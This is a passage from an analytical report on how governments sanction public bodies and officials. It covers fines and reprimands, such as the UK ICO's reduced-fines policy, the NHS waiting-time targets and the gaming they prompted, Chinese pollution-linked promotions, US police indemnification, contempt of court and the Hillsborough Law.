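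In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million for each day that it failed to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission withheld the money from Poland's EU funds. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022, nine months after the order, and the Court halved the daily penalty the following April because Poland had partly complied. The penalty probably influenced Poland less than the roughly €35 billion in pandemic recovery money that the Commission had made conditional on the same reform. A year of daily penalties came to €365 million, about a hundredth of that sum.

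Hungary received a similar penalty in June 2024, a lump sum of €200 million plus €1 million a day, for restricting access to asylum. The Commission also deducted that money, but a year later the government had not changed the rules. The Court imposes most of these penalties on states that have already defied it once, so they fall on unusually stubborn offenders. A low success rate among them would not show that the threat fails to influence other governments. Hungary's restrictions were also central to its government's appeal to voters, and both Levinson and Rosenthal expect payments to have little effect in such cases.

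## What happened when the UK data regulator cut back fines on public bodies?

Most of the cases so far involve regulators that began to punish public bodies or punished them more harshly. But in June 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, began a two-year trial in which it would mostly reprimand public authorities instead of using the power Parliament had given it to fine them.

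### Punishing victims twice

John Edwards, who had become Information Commissioner that January, announced the trial in a letter to public bodies, published by the ICO (2022). The ICO would investigate them as before but fine them only in "the most egregious cases". In other cases it would publish a reprimand, along with the amount it would have fined them, or use other powers such as an enforcement notice, a binding order to fix a fault. In return, Edwards expected public bodies to spend more time and money on data protection.

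He gave two reasons. He doubted that large fines deter public bodies as well as they deter companies, because no shareholders or directors lose money. He also argued that a fine comes out of the budget for services, so "people affected by a breach get punished twice", once by the leak and again by the cuts.

The strength of the second reason depends on who the victims are. A patient whose hospital leaks her records may need that hospital again, so a cut in its budget could hurt her. But one of the first bodies to benefit from the policy was the Cabinet Office, which had published the names and addresses of more than 1,000 people on the New Year Honours list. Few of them would notice a cut in the Cabinet Office's budget.

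Even at a hospital, most people who lose from a fine are not victims of the breach. Suppose a hospital with 500,000 patients leaks the records of 1,000 of them and pays a £1 million fine out of its budget for care. If all patients lose equally, each loses £2, so the victims together bear £2,000 of the £1 million. The stronger form of the argument is that a fine harms the public in general, and the regulator must then weigh that harm against any future leaks the fine would prevent.

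Edwards's two reasons also partly conflict. A fine that leads to cuts in services hasn't been refunded, so it will fail to deter managers only if they don't much mind the cuts. If the parent government refunds the fine, the victims don't lose any services.

### Twelve cases and their discounts

From July 2022 to June 2024 the ICO issued 77 reprimands, 60 of them to public bodies, according to its *Post-implementation review* (2024). Public bodies had received 39 in the previous two years, so the number rose by 54 percent. But it had already risen before the trial began, from 15 in the two years before that, though the pandemic may have affected the figure of 39.

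The most common fault was disclosing personal data to the wrong person, which accounted for 21 of the reprimands. Some involved emails that showed every recipient the addresses of the others. Another 13 reprimands were for mishandling people's requests to see their own data.

The reviewers also listed twelve cases in which the policy had reduced or removed a fine. The table shows six of them.

| Public body | What went wrong | Fine without the policy | Outcome |
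|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A company used pupils' learning records for commercial purposes | £10.03 million | Reprimand |
| Police Service of Northern Ireland | Spreadsheet disclosed details of its workforce | £5.6 million | £750,000 fine |
| London Borough of Hackney | Hackers encrypted 440,000 files | £1.35 million | Reprimand |
| Tavistock and Portman NHS trust | Email revealed sensitive personal data | £784,800 | £78,400 fine |
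| Ministry of Defence | Email revealed the addresses of Afghans eligible to move to the UK | £700,000 | £350,000 fine |
| Cabinet Office | Published addresses of people receiving honours | £500,000 | £50,000 fine |

The ICO estimated that without the policy it would have imposed £23.2 million in fines across the twelve cases. It actually imposed £1.2 million, and it attributed the £22 million difference to the trial. But three of the twelve decisions, including the one on the Northern Irish police, came after the trial ended. Without those three, the estimate drops to £15.3 million and the actual fines to £478,400. The Department for Education alone accounts for almost two-thirds of the £15.3 million.

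The larger figures were also only proposals, which the public bodies could have challenged. The commissioner had withdrawn two of his four initial findings against Hackney, so the council might have paid less than £1.35 million anyway. The ICO had fined the Cabinet Office in 2021, and it reduced that fine to settle an appeal.

Even so, public bodies paid only about 5 percent of the estimated fines across the twelve cases. For a public body that expected such a large discount, any deterrence would have had to come mainly from the reprimands.

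### What public bodies told the reviewers

The ICO's own economists carried out the review, though they had not helped to design or run the trial. They consulted more than 150 people outside the ICO, mostly chief operating officers of government departments and data protection officers, who check that their organisations follow data protection law. They also held workshops, interviewed three organisations and compared the policies of other countries' regulators.

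The main survey covered 28 data protection officers in central and devolved government in 2022 and 22 in 2024, so one officer's answer could change a 2024 result by more than 4 percentage points. The mix of respondents also changed. In 2022, 23 of the 28 worked in central government, compared with only 14 of the 22 in 2024.

Most officers in the 2024 survey thought that published reprimands were an effective deterrent, mainly because they damage a department's reputation. One workshop participant called such a public finding "much more significant than a fine". Nearly half of the 22 officers said their organisation had improved its procedures or introduced new ones because of the ICO's new approach.

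Reprimands also led some departments to learn from others' mistakes. After the ICO reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, for failing to redact information, seven of ten departments reported changing their own procedures. These are the departments' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the departments leaked less information afterwards.

The effect on the reprimanded bodies was less clear. Several told the reviewers that they had started to fix the fault as soon as they discovered it, before the ICO acted. But the Ministry of Defence, reprimanded for its backlog of requests from people who wanted to see their data, said the reprimand had helped it get the resources to clear the backlog. The Californian sewage operator wanted a fine for much the same reason, so that his council would pay for repairs.

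A reprimand can damage a body's reputation only if people hear about it. By August 2024, each of the 41 reprimands published since April 2023 had received between 345 and 2,790 views on the ICO's website, including some from the ICO's own staff. Newspapers may have reached many more people, but some officers thought reprimands had only a limited deterrent effect because the media rarely covered them.

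Eighteen of the 22 officers agreed that fines hurt the victims of a breach by reducing the money for services. One organisation said a fine would force it to stop funding a victims' support group or its work on a particular type of crime. But the Department for Work and Pensions said it has to pay everyone who qualifies for benefits, so the money for a fine would have to come from elsewhere, ultimately from the Treasury.

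Officers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland pointed out that fines on public bodies there go to the Treasury in London, with no guarantee that the money will return. The "punished twice" argument is therefore stronger for those bodies than for a ministry whose fine goes back to its own government, but the policy covers both.

Outside central government, many data protection officers were unhappy with the trial. Several said it was harder to argue for staff and money once senior managers no longer feared a fine, a complaint that was common in health and policing. One officer avoided publicising the policy so that colleagues would still think the ICO might fine them. This is some evidence against Edwards's first reason, because it suggests that the threat of a fine had influenced managers. However, data protection officers benefit from rules that make managers listen to them, so their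 complaints are not neutral evidence.

The difference between central government and other public bodies may be the most informative result. The ICO cut fines for all of them, but offered extra meetings and advice mainly to central departments. Satisfaction was highest where the ICO did both, and there were more complaints where it only cut fines. This suggests that the meetings and advice helped more than the lower fines did. However, central departments differ from hospitals and councils in many other ways, and their officers were split on the benefits. Eight of the 22 thought that more contact with the ICO had improved compliance, and eight saw no difference.

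The reviewers concluded that the trial "isn't a straightforward success or failure", but judged it "impactful" overall. They found little clear evidence that public bodies had invested more money in data protection, which Edwards had asked for in return for lower fines.

### Why breach reports can't settle the question

Public bodies reported 5 percent more breaches in the first year of the trial than in the year before, and the number rose another 19 percent in the second. Complaints from the public fell slightly at first, but by the second year they were 17 percent higher than before the trial.

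These figures don't show that conduct got worse. Public bodies report their own breaches, and a body that expects a reprimand may be more willing to report than one that expects a fine. Suppose public bodies have 100 breaches a year and report 40 percent of them. If breaches fall to 80 but the share reported rises to 60 percent, the ICO receives 48 reports instead of 40, even though conduct has improved.

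Time also passes between a breach, its discovery and any complaint about it, and some breaches begin with a cyberattack that the public body could not have prevented. The reviewers had not expected the trial to visibly affect these figures within two years.

The trial had no control group either, because the policy applied to every public body in the UK. During the trial, the ICO lowered fines, began publishing reprimands and worked more closely with central government, so even a clear improvement would not have shown which of these changes was responsible.

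### The decision to continue

In December 2024 the commissioner decided to keep the policy. In *Statement on the public sector approach*, Edwards (2024) acknowledged unintended consequences and promised to do more for organisations outside central government. He also opened a consultation, but only on which organisations the policy should cover and when a breach is serious enough for a fine.

The consultation drew 112 responses, according to the ICO's *Summary of responses to our consultation on the revised approach*. About 63 percent agreed with the proposed test for a serious breach, and 26 percent disagreed. Nine respondents opposed the policy itself and wanted tougher enforcement, including more fines. The main objections were that a damaged reputation is not enough to raise standards and that a weaker threat of fines undermines the case for spending on data protection. Two respondents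 questioned whether the policy was legal, and one argued that the GDPR requires the commissioner to impose fines.

The ICO replied that the commissioner has broad discretion over enforcement and that fines take money from public services. It added that its review "does not support the view that not fining public authorities is ineffective". That is true, but the review had no control group, so it couldn't have shown that the policy was effective either.

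Some respondents suggested ways to keep fines without harming services. One was to let a body spend its fine on better data protection, much as small Californian towns can spend theirs on sewage repairs. The ICO thought it probably lacked the power to require this. Another was to fine any body that reported three significant breaches in 18 months. The ICO replied that it already takes earlier breaches into account. Such a rule would also give a body with two recent breaches a reason to hide a third.

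The ICO's *Public sector approach* (November 2025) lists three factors that can make a breach "egregious", which are serious harm or a high risk of it, intent or a high degree of negligence, and similar past breaches. If the ICO decides to fine a public body, it can still reduce the amount in a final step. In the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), Edwards argued that he could put pressure on public bodies through senior officials, parliamentary committees and Parliament, and that this often achieves more than a fine.

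The policy doesn't cover charities, although a fine that reduces a charity's budget also hurts the people it serves. In June 2025 the ICO fined Birthlink, a Scottish charity, £18,000 for destroying about 4,800 records, some of which held irreplaceable letters and photographs from birth parents. That December, according to the ICO's *Post Office reprimanded over Horizon IT scandal victims entirely preventable data breach* (2025), it considered fining the Post Office up to £1.094 million but issued a reprimand instead because it did not consider the breach egregious. The Post Office, which the government wholly owns, had published the personal details of 502 postmasters caught up in the Horizon scandal, in which faulty software led to wrongful prosecutions. The different outcomes match the offenders' legal status more closely than they match the argument that fines harm people who rely on services.

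### The Afghan leaks

The Ministry of Defence twice leaked the details of Afghans seeking to move to the UK. The ICO fined it £350,000 for the first leak, the 2021 email. In a much larger breach in February 2022, the ministry lost control of a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 people linked to British forces. It discovered this in August 2023, when part of the spreadsheet appeared online, but a court injunction stopped the public from learning of it until July 2025.

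When news of the larger leak came out, the ICO called it unacceptable but issued neither a fine nor a reprimand, announcing that "no further regulatory action is required at this time", as quoted in MLex's *No regulatory action over UK government Afghan data breach, privacy watchdog says* (2025). Edwards said he had made a judgement about how to use the ICO's resources, and that his office had made sure the ministry found and corrected the causes, according to MLex's *UK watchdog explains reasons for not acting in defense ministry Afghan data* (2025).

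The case looks like a strong candidate for a fine under the criteria the ICO published four months later. The leak put thousands of people at risk, and the ministry had made a similar mistake the year before. But the ICO fined the ministry for the earlier leak only after this one had happened, so this one doesn't show that the fine failed to deter.

The ministry told the ICO about a "serious data breach" two days after discovering it, and the ICO counted this as proper notice within the 72-hour legal limit. Erdos (2025), in *How Exposed?*, objected that the GDPR also requires a notification to include certain details, such as the nature of the breach.

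Secrecy is a particular problem for a policy that relies on publicity. For almost two years the ICO could not have published a reprimand without revealing the leak. Parliament could not apply pressure either until the injunction ended. A House of Commons committee that might have held the ministry to account then questioned its regulator, asking Edwards whether he had followed his usual approach, according to the ICO's *2022 Ministry of Defence Data Breach* (2025).

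### Fewer reprimands too

The ICO now issues far fewer reprimands than it did during the trial, when it averaged more than 38 a year. It issued nine in 2024/25 and seven in 2025/26, to public and private bodies together, according to *Objective 1*, its account of the year. There may have been fewer serious breaches, or the ICO may have finished fewer investigations, but either way public bodies now see fewer examples to learn from.

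The ICO also issued two enforcement notices in 2025/26, after none the year before, and fined Police Scotland £66,000. Officers had copied the entire contents of the phone of a person who reported an alleged crime, and the force later gave the material to somebody who should not have had it. The ICO reduced the fine because the force is a public body, according to the ICO's *Police Scotland fined £66k and reprimanded following serious data mishandling* (2026). In the same year it fined Capita, a private company, £14 million after a cyberattack.

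In January 2026 the ICO and the government signed an agreement. In the text published by HM Government, ministers and senior officials commit to the ICO's approach to the public sector. The government also promised a central data protection team, new training for all civil servants and an annual public statement on its compliance. Both sides agreed to a "no surprises approach". Closer contact may help the ICO prevent breaches, but it could also make the ICO more reluctant to punish the departments it works with.

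Police forces are still among the offenders. In September 2026 the ICO issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice to the Metropolitan Police, whose staff had shared information about suspected shoplifters on a platform that the force had not approved. They used it from March 2023 to September 2024. During that time the ICO published reprimands of Surrey and Sussex police over an app that recorded phone calls, but these evidently did not lead the Metropolitan Police to check its own software in time. In October the ICO also reprimanded Staffordshire Police for a breach involving domestic abuse (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Staffordshire Police After Domestic Abuse Breach*).

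Some public bodies have received more than one reprimand. The Ministry of Justice received two of the 41 that the ICO published between April 2023 and June 2024. This is weak evidence that the first reprimand failed, since a department that handles so much sensitive data will have more breaches than most. A second reprimand for the same fault would be stronger evidence.

### What a better test would need

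The ICO could have learned more by keeping some public bodies under the old rules. It could, for example, have randomly assigned councils to four groups, with either full or reduced fines and with or without extra advice. Treating similar offenders differently might have invited legal challenges, so it would have been more practical to introduce the policy in stages, with councils one year and hospitals the next.

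The test would also need a measure of conduct that doesn't depend on public bodies reporting their own mistakes. Inspectors could audit a random sample, or send requests for personal data and count how many bodies answer within the legal deadline. Suppose that councils without advice answer 70 percent of these requests on time whether they face full or reduced fines, and that councils with advice answer 85 percent at either level of fines. The ICO could then conclude that advice had helped and that cutting fines had done no measurable harm. If the figure fell to 60 percent in the group with reduced fines and no advice, the complaints from officers outside central government would look justified.

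A better study would measure all the councils, including those that had never had a serious breach, because a policy on fines is also meant to influence them. The twelve cases in which the ICO punished a body are too few to divide into groups. The study would also need baseline figures from before the announcement, which the ICO mostly lacked, and a period longer than two years, since the Metropolitan Police received its reprimand two years after it had stopped using the platform.

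## Can sanctions on officials do what fines on budgets do not?

A fine threatens an organisation's budget, and a reprimand from the UK data regulator threatens its reputation, but neither necessarily harms the person in charge. Governments can instead threaten the official's own job, promotion, reputation or savings.

Suppose, in the filter example, that a minister dismisses the head of any plant that inspectors catch without a filter. If inspectors catch one in five of these plants, a head who doesn't install a filter has a one-in-five chance of losing her job, whatever happens to the budget. The parent government can't undo her dismissal with a grant, although it could quietly find her another post. The threat works only if somebody is willing to dismiss her and if inspectors, not the head herself, decide what gets recorded.

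### Hospital managers who could lose their jobs

In the 1990s, patients of the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's tax-funded health system, could wait more than a year for a planned operation. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 no patient in England should wait more than 18 months for admission. The limit would then fall by three months a year, to six months in March 2005. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation a yearly rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on a few targets, including waiting times. It could dismiss the senior managers of hospitals that did badly, and it gave successful hospitals more freedom, such as the right to keep some of their surpluses. Managers usually build their careers within the NHS, so a bad published rating could also hurt their chances of getting another job there.

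Critics called this system "targets and terror". Scotland, which had taken control of its own health service in 1999, did not copy it. The Scottish government kept a 12-month limit on waits but did not publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten managers who missed the limit.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland. They calculated how much the share of patients with long waits changed in each country between the late 1990s and March 2004, then subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. For example, if the share fell by 5 percentage points in England and rose by 1 in Scotland, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 points. The table gives their results, and its last column compares the smaller estimates with the English level in June 1997.

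| Patients waiting more than | Fall in England relative to Scotland | Fall as a share of the 1997 level |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 to 9 percentage points | about 20% |
| 9 months | 4 points or more | about 35% |
| 12 months | 2 to 3 points or more | about 60% |

The longest waits, which the targets covered first, fell by the largest proportion. England was also spending more on health. When Propper and colleagues adjusted for spending or staff numbers, the effect was smaller but still statistically significant. They valued the time patients saved at about £58 million a year, roughly 0.1 percent of the NHS budget, without counting any benefit to people who waited less than six months.

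This is some of the best evidence that a public body responds when its managers' jobs are at risk. But it comes from only two countries, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that changed only in England. The English government also introduced stricter targets, published ratings and the threat of dismissal together, so Propper and colleagues could not separate their effects, and the ratings might have worked without the sackings.

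### How managers met the targets

Managers could also meet a target by changing the records or neglecting whatever the target left out. Bevan and Hood (2006) collected examples of both in *What's Measured Is What Matters*.

The government wanted ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some ambulance services managed only 40 percent. By the end of 2002–03, the first year in which this was a key target for their ratings, even the worst reported nearly 70 percent. But inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. In some services, recorded response times spiked at eight minutes. The services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they classified this way ranged from less than 10 percent to more than half.

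Hospitals had four hours to deal with each emergency department patient. The share who stayed longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. Some hospitals achieved this partly by making patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were sure they could see them within the limit. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when officials measured performance. In 2004–05, 96 percent of patients were dealt with within the limit according to official figures, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said they had been.

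In the worst example, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The hospital's star rating would not have reflected this. A separate study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its treatment.

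Nobody systematically checked the data, so Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations had manipulated their figures. They feared this share would grow, because a manager who reports a missed target gets a worse rating than one who hides it.

False records probably do not fully explain the fall in waiting times for operations. Propper and colleagues also measured waits from hospitals' records of patients they had treated. Neither government used these records to judge performance, so managers had little reason to falsify them. The effect was about the same size as in the published waiting lists. According to OHE (2016), a health economics research organisation, a later study found that quality of care did not suffer, based on death rates and other measures. Average results could still hide serious harm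 in one clinic, like that at the eye hospital.

Figures can mislead even when nobody's job is at risk. Scotland left patients out of its published waiting lists if they had turned down an appointment or doctors considered their cases low priority. In December 2002 this removed about 30,000 of the 109,000 people waiting. Scotland appeared to have met its 12-month limit, but would have missed it under English rules.

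The government published its last star ratings in July 2005, according to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006). It kept the targets, and by 2008 it had cut the maximum wait to 18 weeks, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*.

### Promotion and river pollution in China

English managers risked losing their jobs. Local leaders in China also compete for better jobs, because the central government ranks them and decides whom to promote. For decades it ranked them mainly on economic growth, which gave them a reason to attract polluting factories. They could also place the factories near a province's downstream border, so that the river carried most of the pollution out of the province.

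In 2005 China's central government set binding targets for sulphur dioxide, an air pollutant, and chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of how much oxygen it takes to break down the pollution in water. Local leaders who missed the targets could receive an official demerit or lose their posts. In 2007 the government added that these results would outweigh all of a local leader's other achievements.

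Kahn, Li and Zhao studied what happened to the rivers in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (2015) and an earlier version, *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013). The earlier version used readings from 499 monitoring stations between 2004 and 2010, 127 of them on provincial borders. In 2005, COD averaged 10.49 milligrams per litre at the borders and 7.04 inside provinces, which fits the suspicion that leaders were exporting pollution. COD then fell significantly, and faster at the borders. Pulp and paper mills, the main industrial source of COD, also became less likely to open near rivers.

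Levels of petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol did not fall faster at the borders. These pollutants are more harmful to health than COD, but they did not affect anyone's promotion. Local leaders apparently knew how to clean up rivers but did so only for the pollutant on which the government judged them.

The central government ran the monitoring stations, so local leaders had much less chance to falsify data than the English ambulance services did, which makes the improvement in COD more believable. But the data include only one year before the new rules, which is too short to show whether pollution at the borders was already falling faster. The government also began letting downstream provinces report upstream ones for dirty water, and that may account for part of the change.

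UChicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*, another study of Chinese rivers, found the same narrow response. Local officials strictly enforced water rules on firms that the central government tracked and left other firms alone. The tracked firms became much less productive, and the others continued to pollute.

Promotions also stop motivating officials who don't expect another one, so Kahn and colleagues expected younger leaders to try harder. A regulator could not copy the method on its own, since only an official's superiors can promote her. If those superiors want economic growth more than a clean river, they will not use promotions to protect the river.

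### Why police officers almost never pay

A person harmed by an official can sometimes sue that official directly, even if the official's superiors object. American police officers, for example, can be sued for violating someone's civil rights. Judges have long assumed that officers who lose must pay the damages themselves.

Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, asked 140 police agencies whether officers contribute when plaintiffs win money in civil rights cases, and got usable answers from 44 large agencies and 37 smaller ones. In the large agencies, plaintiffs won money in about 9,225 such cases between 2006 and 2011, and officers contributed in 0.41 percent of them, or about 38. In the smaller agencies, no officer paid anything.

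Nearly all of the exceptions were in New York City, where officers contributed in 34 cases. They paid $114,000 in total, with a median payment of $2,125, according to Route Fifty's *When Cops Violate Civil Rights, It's City Taxpayers Who Pay* (2014). Only one New York officer paid an entire settlement, $16,500, after his dog attacked someone while he was off duty.

Courts also awarded $3.9 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer, and officers paid none of it. Governments paid even for officers they had sacked or prosecutors had charged with crimes, and some paid where a law or their own policy forbade it. In the model's terms, moving the penalty from the agency to the person did not remove the refund, because the employer refunded 99.98 percent of the money overall.

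Government employers have several reasons to pay the damages awarded against their officers. Few officers could pay a large award themselves, so the victim might get nothing if the city refused. Fear of lawsuits can also make staff less productive, as Rosenthal pointed out. The US Supreme Court has worried that such lawsuits discourage talented people from entering public service, as SCOTUSblog explains.

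Cities also had a tactical reason to keep officers legally liable. Schwartz found that government lawyers sometimes suggested that an officer might have to pay personally, which persuaded plaintiffs to settle for less and led to smaller punitive awards. The city then paid anyway. Because the officer's apparent inability to pay saved the city money, the city had little reason to make the rules clearer.

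Schwartz's evidence shows that these officers faced almost no financial risk, but not what would happen if they did. A city could make each officer pay a small part of an award, such as 1 percent, up to $2,000, and pay the victim the rest itself. Employers would be barred from refunding the officer's share, but those that ignored existing bans on refunds might ignore this one too.

### When a court finds officials in contempt

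Courts can do more than award damages. If an agency disobeys a court order, a judge can hold the agency or its officials in contempt and, in principle, fine them or jail an official until they obey. The judge doesn't need the parent government's permission to do this. Justice Souter was counting on contempt fines in the Fernald case.

Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, studied how often such sanctions take effect against the US federal government. He searched thousands of cases and found more than 80 opinions in which a court held an agency or its officials in contempt, according to The Regulatory Review's *Achieving Agency Compliance* (2017). Judges tried to fine an agency in only 12 cases, and higher courts consistently blocked the fines.

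Sovereign immunity is part of the reason. The law that lets people sue federal agencies generally allows courts to order an agency to act but not to award money damages, and scholars disagree about whether a contempt fine counts as damages. Higher courts have avoided the question, blocking nearly every sanction on narrow grounds without ruling that sanctions are impossible, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. An agency that ignores an order will therefore very likely escape a fine, but it can't be certain.

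Top officials have been just as safe from punishment. In *Land v. Dollar* (1951), a dispute over who owned a shipping company, lower courts held senior officials in contempt, but the Supreme Court put the sanctions on hold. Justice Jackson objected that it was "not wholesome" for high officials to be guilty of contempt and that delay would make the example worse. According to the Cato Institute, the parties then settled, so nobody paid or went to jail.

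Parrillo nevertheless thinks a finding of contempt deters officials, because it shames them. Most people, including federal officials, expect officials to obey court orders, so a judge who publicly declares that they have disobeyed one damages their standing with colleagues and other judges. An agency's lawyers have a particular reason to care, since they need the same judges to believe them in later cases. Parrillo calls the effect substantial but imperfect.

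Shame works only on officials who care what judges and colleagues think, and recent cases have tested whether they do. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the US government to bring back planes that were deporting Venezuelans to El Salvador, but the planes did not turn back. In April he found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt. An appeals panel threw out that finding in August, and the appeals court paused his inquiry again when he tried to resume it later that year.

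Orders aimed at a named person have sometimes produced quick results. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the acting head of the immigration enforcement agency to come to court and explain why he should not be held in contempt, after the agency failed to give a detained man a hearing. The agency released the man within days, and the judge cancelled the appearance. He also published a list of 96 court orders that he said the agency had violated in 74 cases. The order to appear resolved one case, but a judge could hardly summon the agency's head for each of the others.

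Even a judge willing to punish an official needs to know whether the agency could have obeyed. Parrillo (2019) found from court records that judges' main difficulty is learning why an agency is falling short and whether it could do more. An agency that misses a deadline may have ignored it, or it may have too few staff. Jailing the manager of a sewage works will not get a filter installed if the city council refuses to pay for it.

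### Hiding the failure

Sanctions on officials give them a reason to prevent failures, but also a reason to hide failures that have already happened. Suppose a filter breaks at a public plant and polluted water escapes. If the plant's head reports the leak, there is a 50% chance that the minister will dismiss her. If she says nothing, there is a 20% chance that someone will find out, in which case she will certainly lose her job. Hiding the leak therefore lowers her chance of dismissal from 50% to 20%.

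The minister could change this by dismissing only one in ten of the heads who report leaks promptly. Reporting a leak would then be safer than hiding it. But a head who knows she will probably keep her job if she reports a leak has less reason to maintain the filter. Ministers must therefore give up some deterrence to learn what is going wrong, unless they can detect failures another way, as the Chinese government did with its own monitoring stations.

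In England, auditors found that nine NHS organisations had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of these cases came to light only because outsiders pressed for answers. But in 2000 St George's, a London hospital organisation, twice drew attention to poor results in its own heart and lung transplant programme and stopped the operations itself. If a government sacks managers for what they disclose, others may be less willing to report problems.

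The UK government's Public Office (Accountability) Bill would punish concealment itself. It is better known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 crush at a Sheffield football stadium that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. An independent inquiry concluded in 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans.

The bill would create a duty of candour, requiring public bodies and officials to be open and truthful with inquiries and investigations. According to Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill*, officials who failed in this duty or misled the public could face criminal charges. The duty would cover ministries, hospitals and councils, and also private companies that provide services under contract to public bodies. For instance, a company that sold faulty software to a government might have to assist the investigation if the faults harmed the public.

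A duty of candour could help where the threat of dismissal fails. An official who expects to lose her job over a leak has nothing more to lose by hiding it, unless hiding it carries its own penalty. But the duty mainly applies once an investigation has started, so it is less useful for leaks that nobody suspects.

The hardest part of the bill to agree was how it should apply to the intelligence services, and on 19 January 2026 the government delayed the bill to resolve this (Roberts, *Transparency and Trust*). After pressure from bereaved families, it agreed that the duty would cover the services, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security (Lawless, 2026, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). Such a process could give investigators the facts without making them public, so an official might avoid the embarrassment that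 usually follows disclosure.

MPs passed the Public Office (Accountability) Bill in July 2026 and sent it to the House of Lords, according to Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026). By October, members of the Lords had proposed amendments for the committee stage, where they examine a bill line by line, but UK Parliament's *Committee stage Amendments on Public Office (Accountability) Bill* recorded no decisions on those it listed. At the end of that month, critics were still complaining that Parliament was not examining the bill closely enough, as in PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026). The bill has not taken effect, so there is no evidence yet on whether it makes officials more honest.

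Prosecution is the harshest personal sanction, and it can reach officials even when the law protects their agency from fines. In *United States v. Dee* (1990), an appeals court upheld the convictions of three civilian Army engineers who had mishandled hazardous waste at a chemical weapons site in Maryland. The engineers got probation and community service. At the time, the same law did not allow punitive fines on their agency, as the Fernald case confirmed. The UK bill would also replace the old offence of misconduct in public office with two offences defined in statute. But prosecutors must usually prove what a particular person did or knew, which is difficult when many people were involved in a decision.

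### Blame, caution and recruitment

A sanction may fall on someone who did not cause the failure. In February 2026 another Minnesota judge held a government lawyer in contempt and set a fine of $500 a day until the authorities returned a released immigrant's identity documents. The lawyer, a military attorney on loan to the local prosecutors, had not taken the documents, but he had to answer for the government in court.

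Senior officials can also shift blame to others. China's central government wrote its pollution targets into contracts with local governments at several levels, so a provincial governor could pass a target down to the cities and blame a mayor if the province missed it. This is fair if the mayor controls the factories, but not if the governor approved them himself. English hospital waiting lists raised a similar problem, because some of the false entries came from junior staff following their hospital's established but incorrect procedures.

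Officials may also protect themselves by avoiding risks that the public would want them to take. About 2 percent of patients die in the operations Bevan and Hood discuss, so a surgeon who performs 100 a year expects two deaths. A third death raises the published death rate by half, even if it was bad luck. There is anecdotal evidence that surgeons respond by refusing high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from surgery. Similarly, the head of a public plant who would lose her job over any leak might shut it down at the slightest fault. That could be right at a uranium plant, but it would be a serious problem at a city's only water works.

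The Supreme Court also feared that personal liability would make police officers too cautious, and gave them qualified immunity partly for that reason. That fear may be justified where officers pay damages themselves, but nobody can tell from American police forces, because officers there hardly ever do.

The same gap makes it hard to know how many good candidates personal sanctions would keep away. The risk is probably greatest where a capable manager is most needed. Suppose two hospitals each need a new chief executive, and one has missed its targets for years because of old buildings and a shortage of surgeons. If the government dismisses chief executives after one bad rating, a good manager will prefer the other hospital, and the failing one may have to hire somebody with fewer options. The government could promise the new manager two years before the ratings count against her, but the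 threat of dismissal would have no force during that time.

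## Can licences, contracts and budget conditions replace fines?

Besides fining an organisation or threatening to dismiss the person in charge, a government can restrict what the organisation may do. It can refuse permission to operate, replace the contractor that runs a site, or withhold money until someone has checked that a fault is fixed.

### Permission to operate

Suppose the regulator closes any plant it catches without a filter until the plant installs one, and a closed plant loses 50,000 a day. If installation takes 100 days, a plant that is caught loses 5 million and still has to buy the filter for 1 million. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, going without a filter costs an average of 0.2 × 6 million = 1.2 million. That is more than the price of the filter, so the plant buys one before it is caught. If installation takes only 60 days, the average cost drops to 0.8 million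 and the plant takes the risk.

Either way, any plant that inspectors catch ends up with a filter, which a fine does not guarantee. A grant from the parent government could replace the lost income, but not the electricity or clean water that the plant's users went without.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has this kind of power over the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation. In 1985 TVA shut all five of its working reactors, three at Browns Ferry in Alabama and two at Sequoyah in Tennessee. In *Fission Stories #44*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, Lochbaum (2011) calls TVA's safety record at the time "abysmal" and puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when describing the shutdowns.

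The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported that consultants hired by TVA had found that the agency lacked the records to prove that all 1,800 safety systems at Sequoyah would work in an accident. At an NRC meeting on the restart, the chairman explained that more questions then arose about TVA's whole nuclear programme, and the reactors stayed shut while TVA dealt with them. A regulator normally has to prove a violation to impose a fine, but here TVA had to prove that its plant was safe, and gaps in its records were enough to keep it closed.

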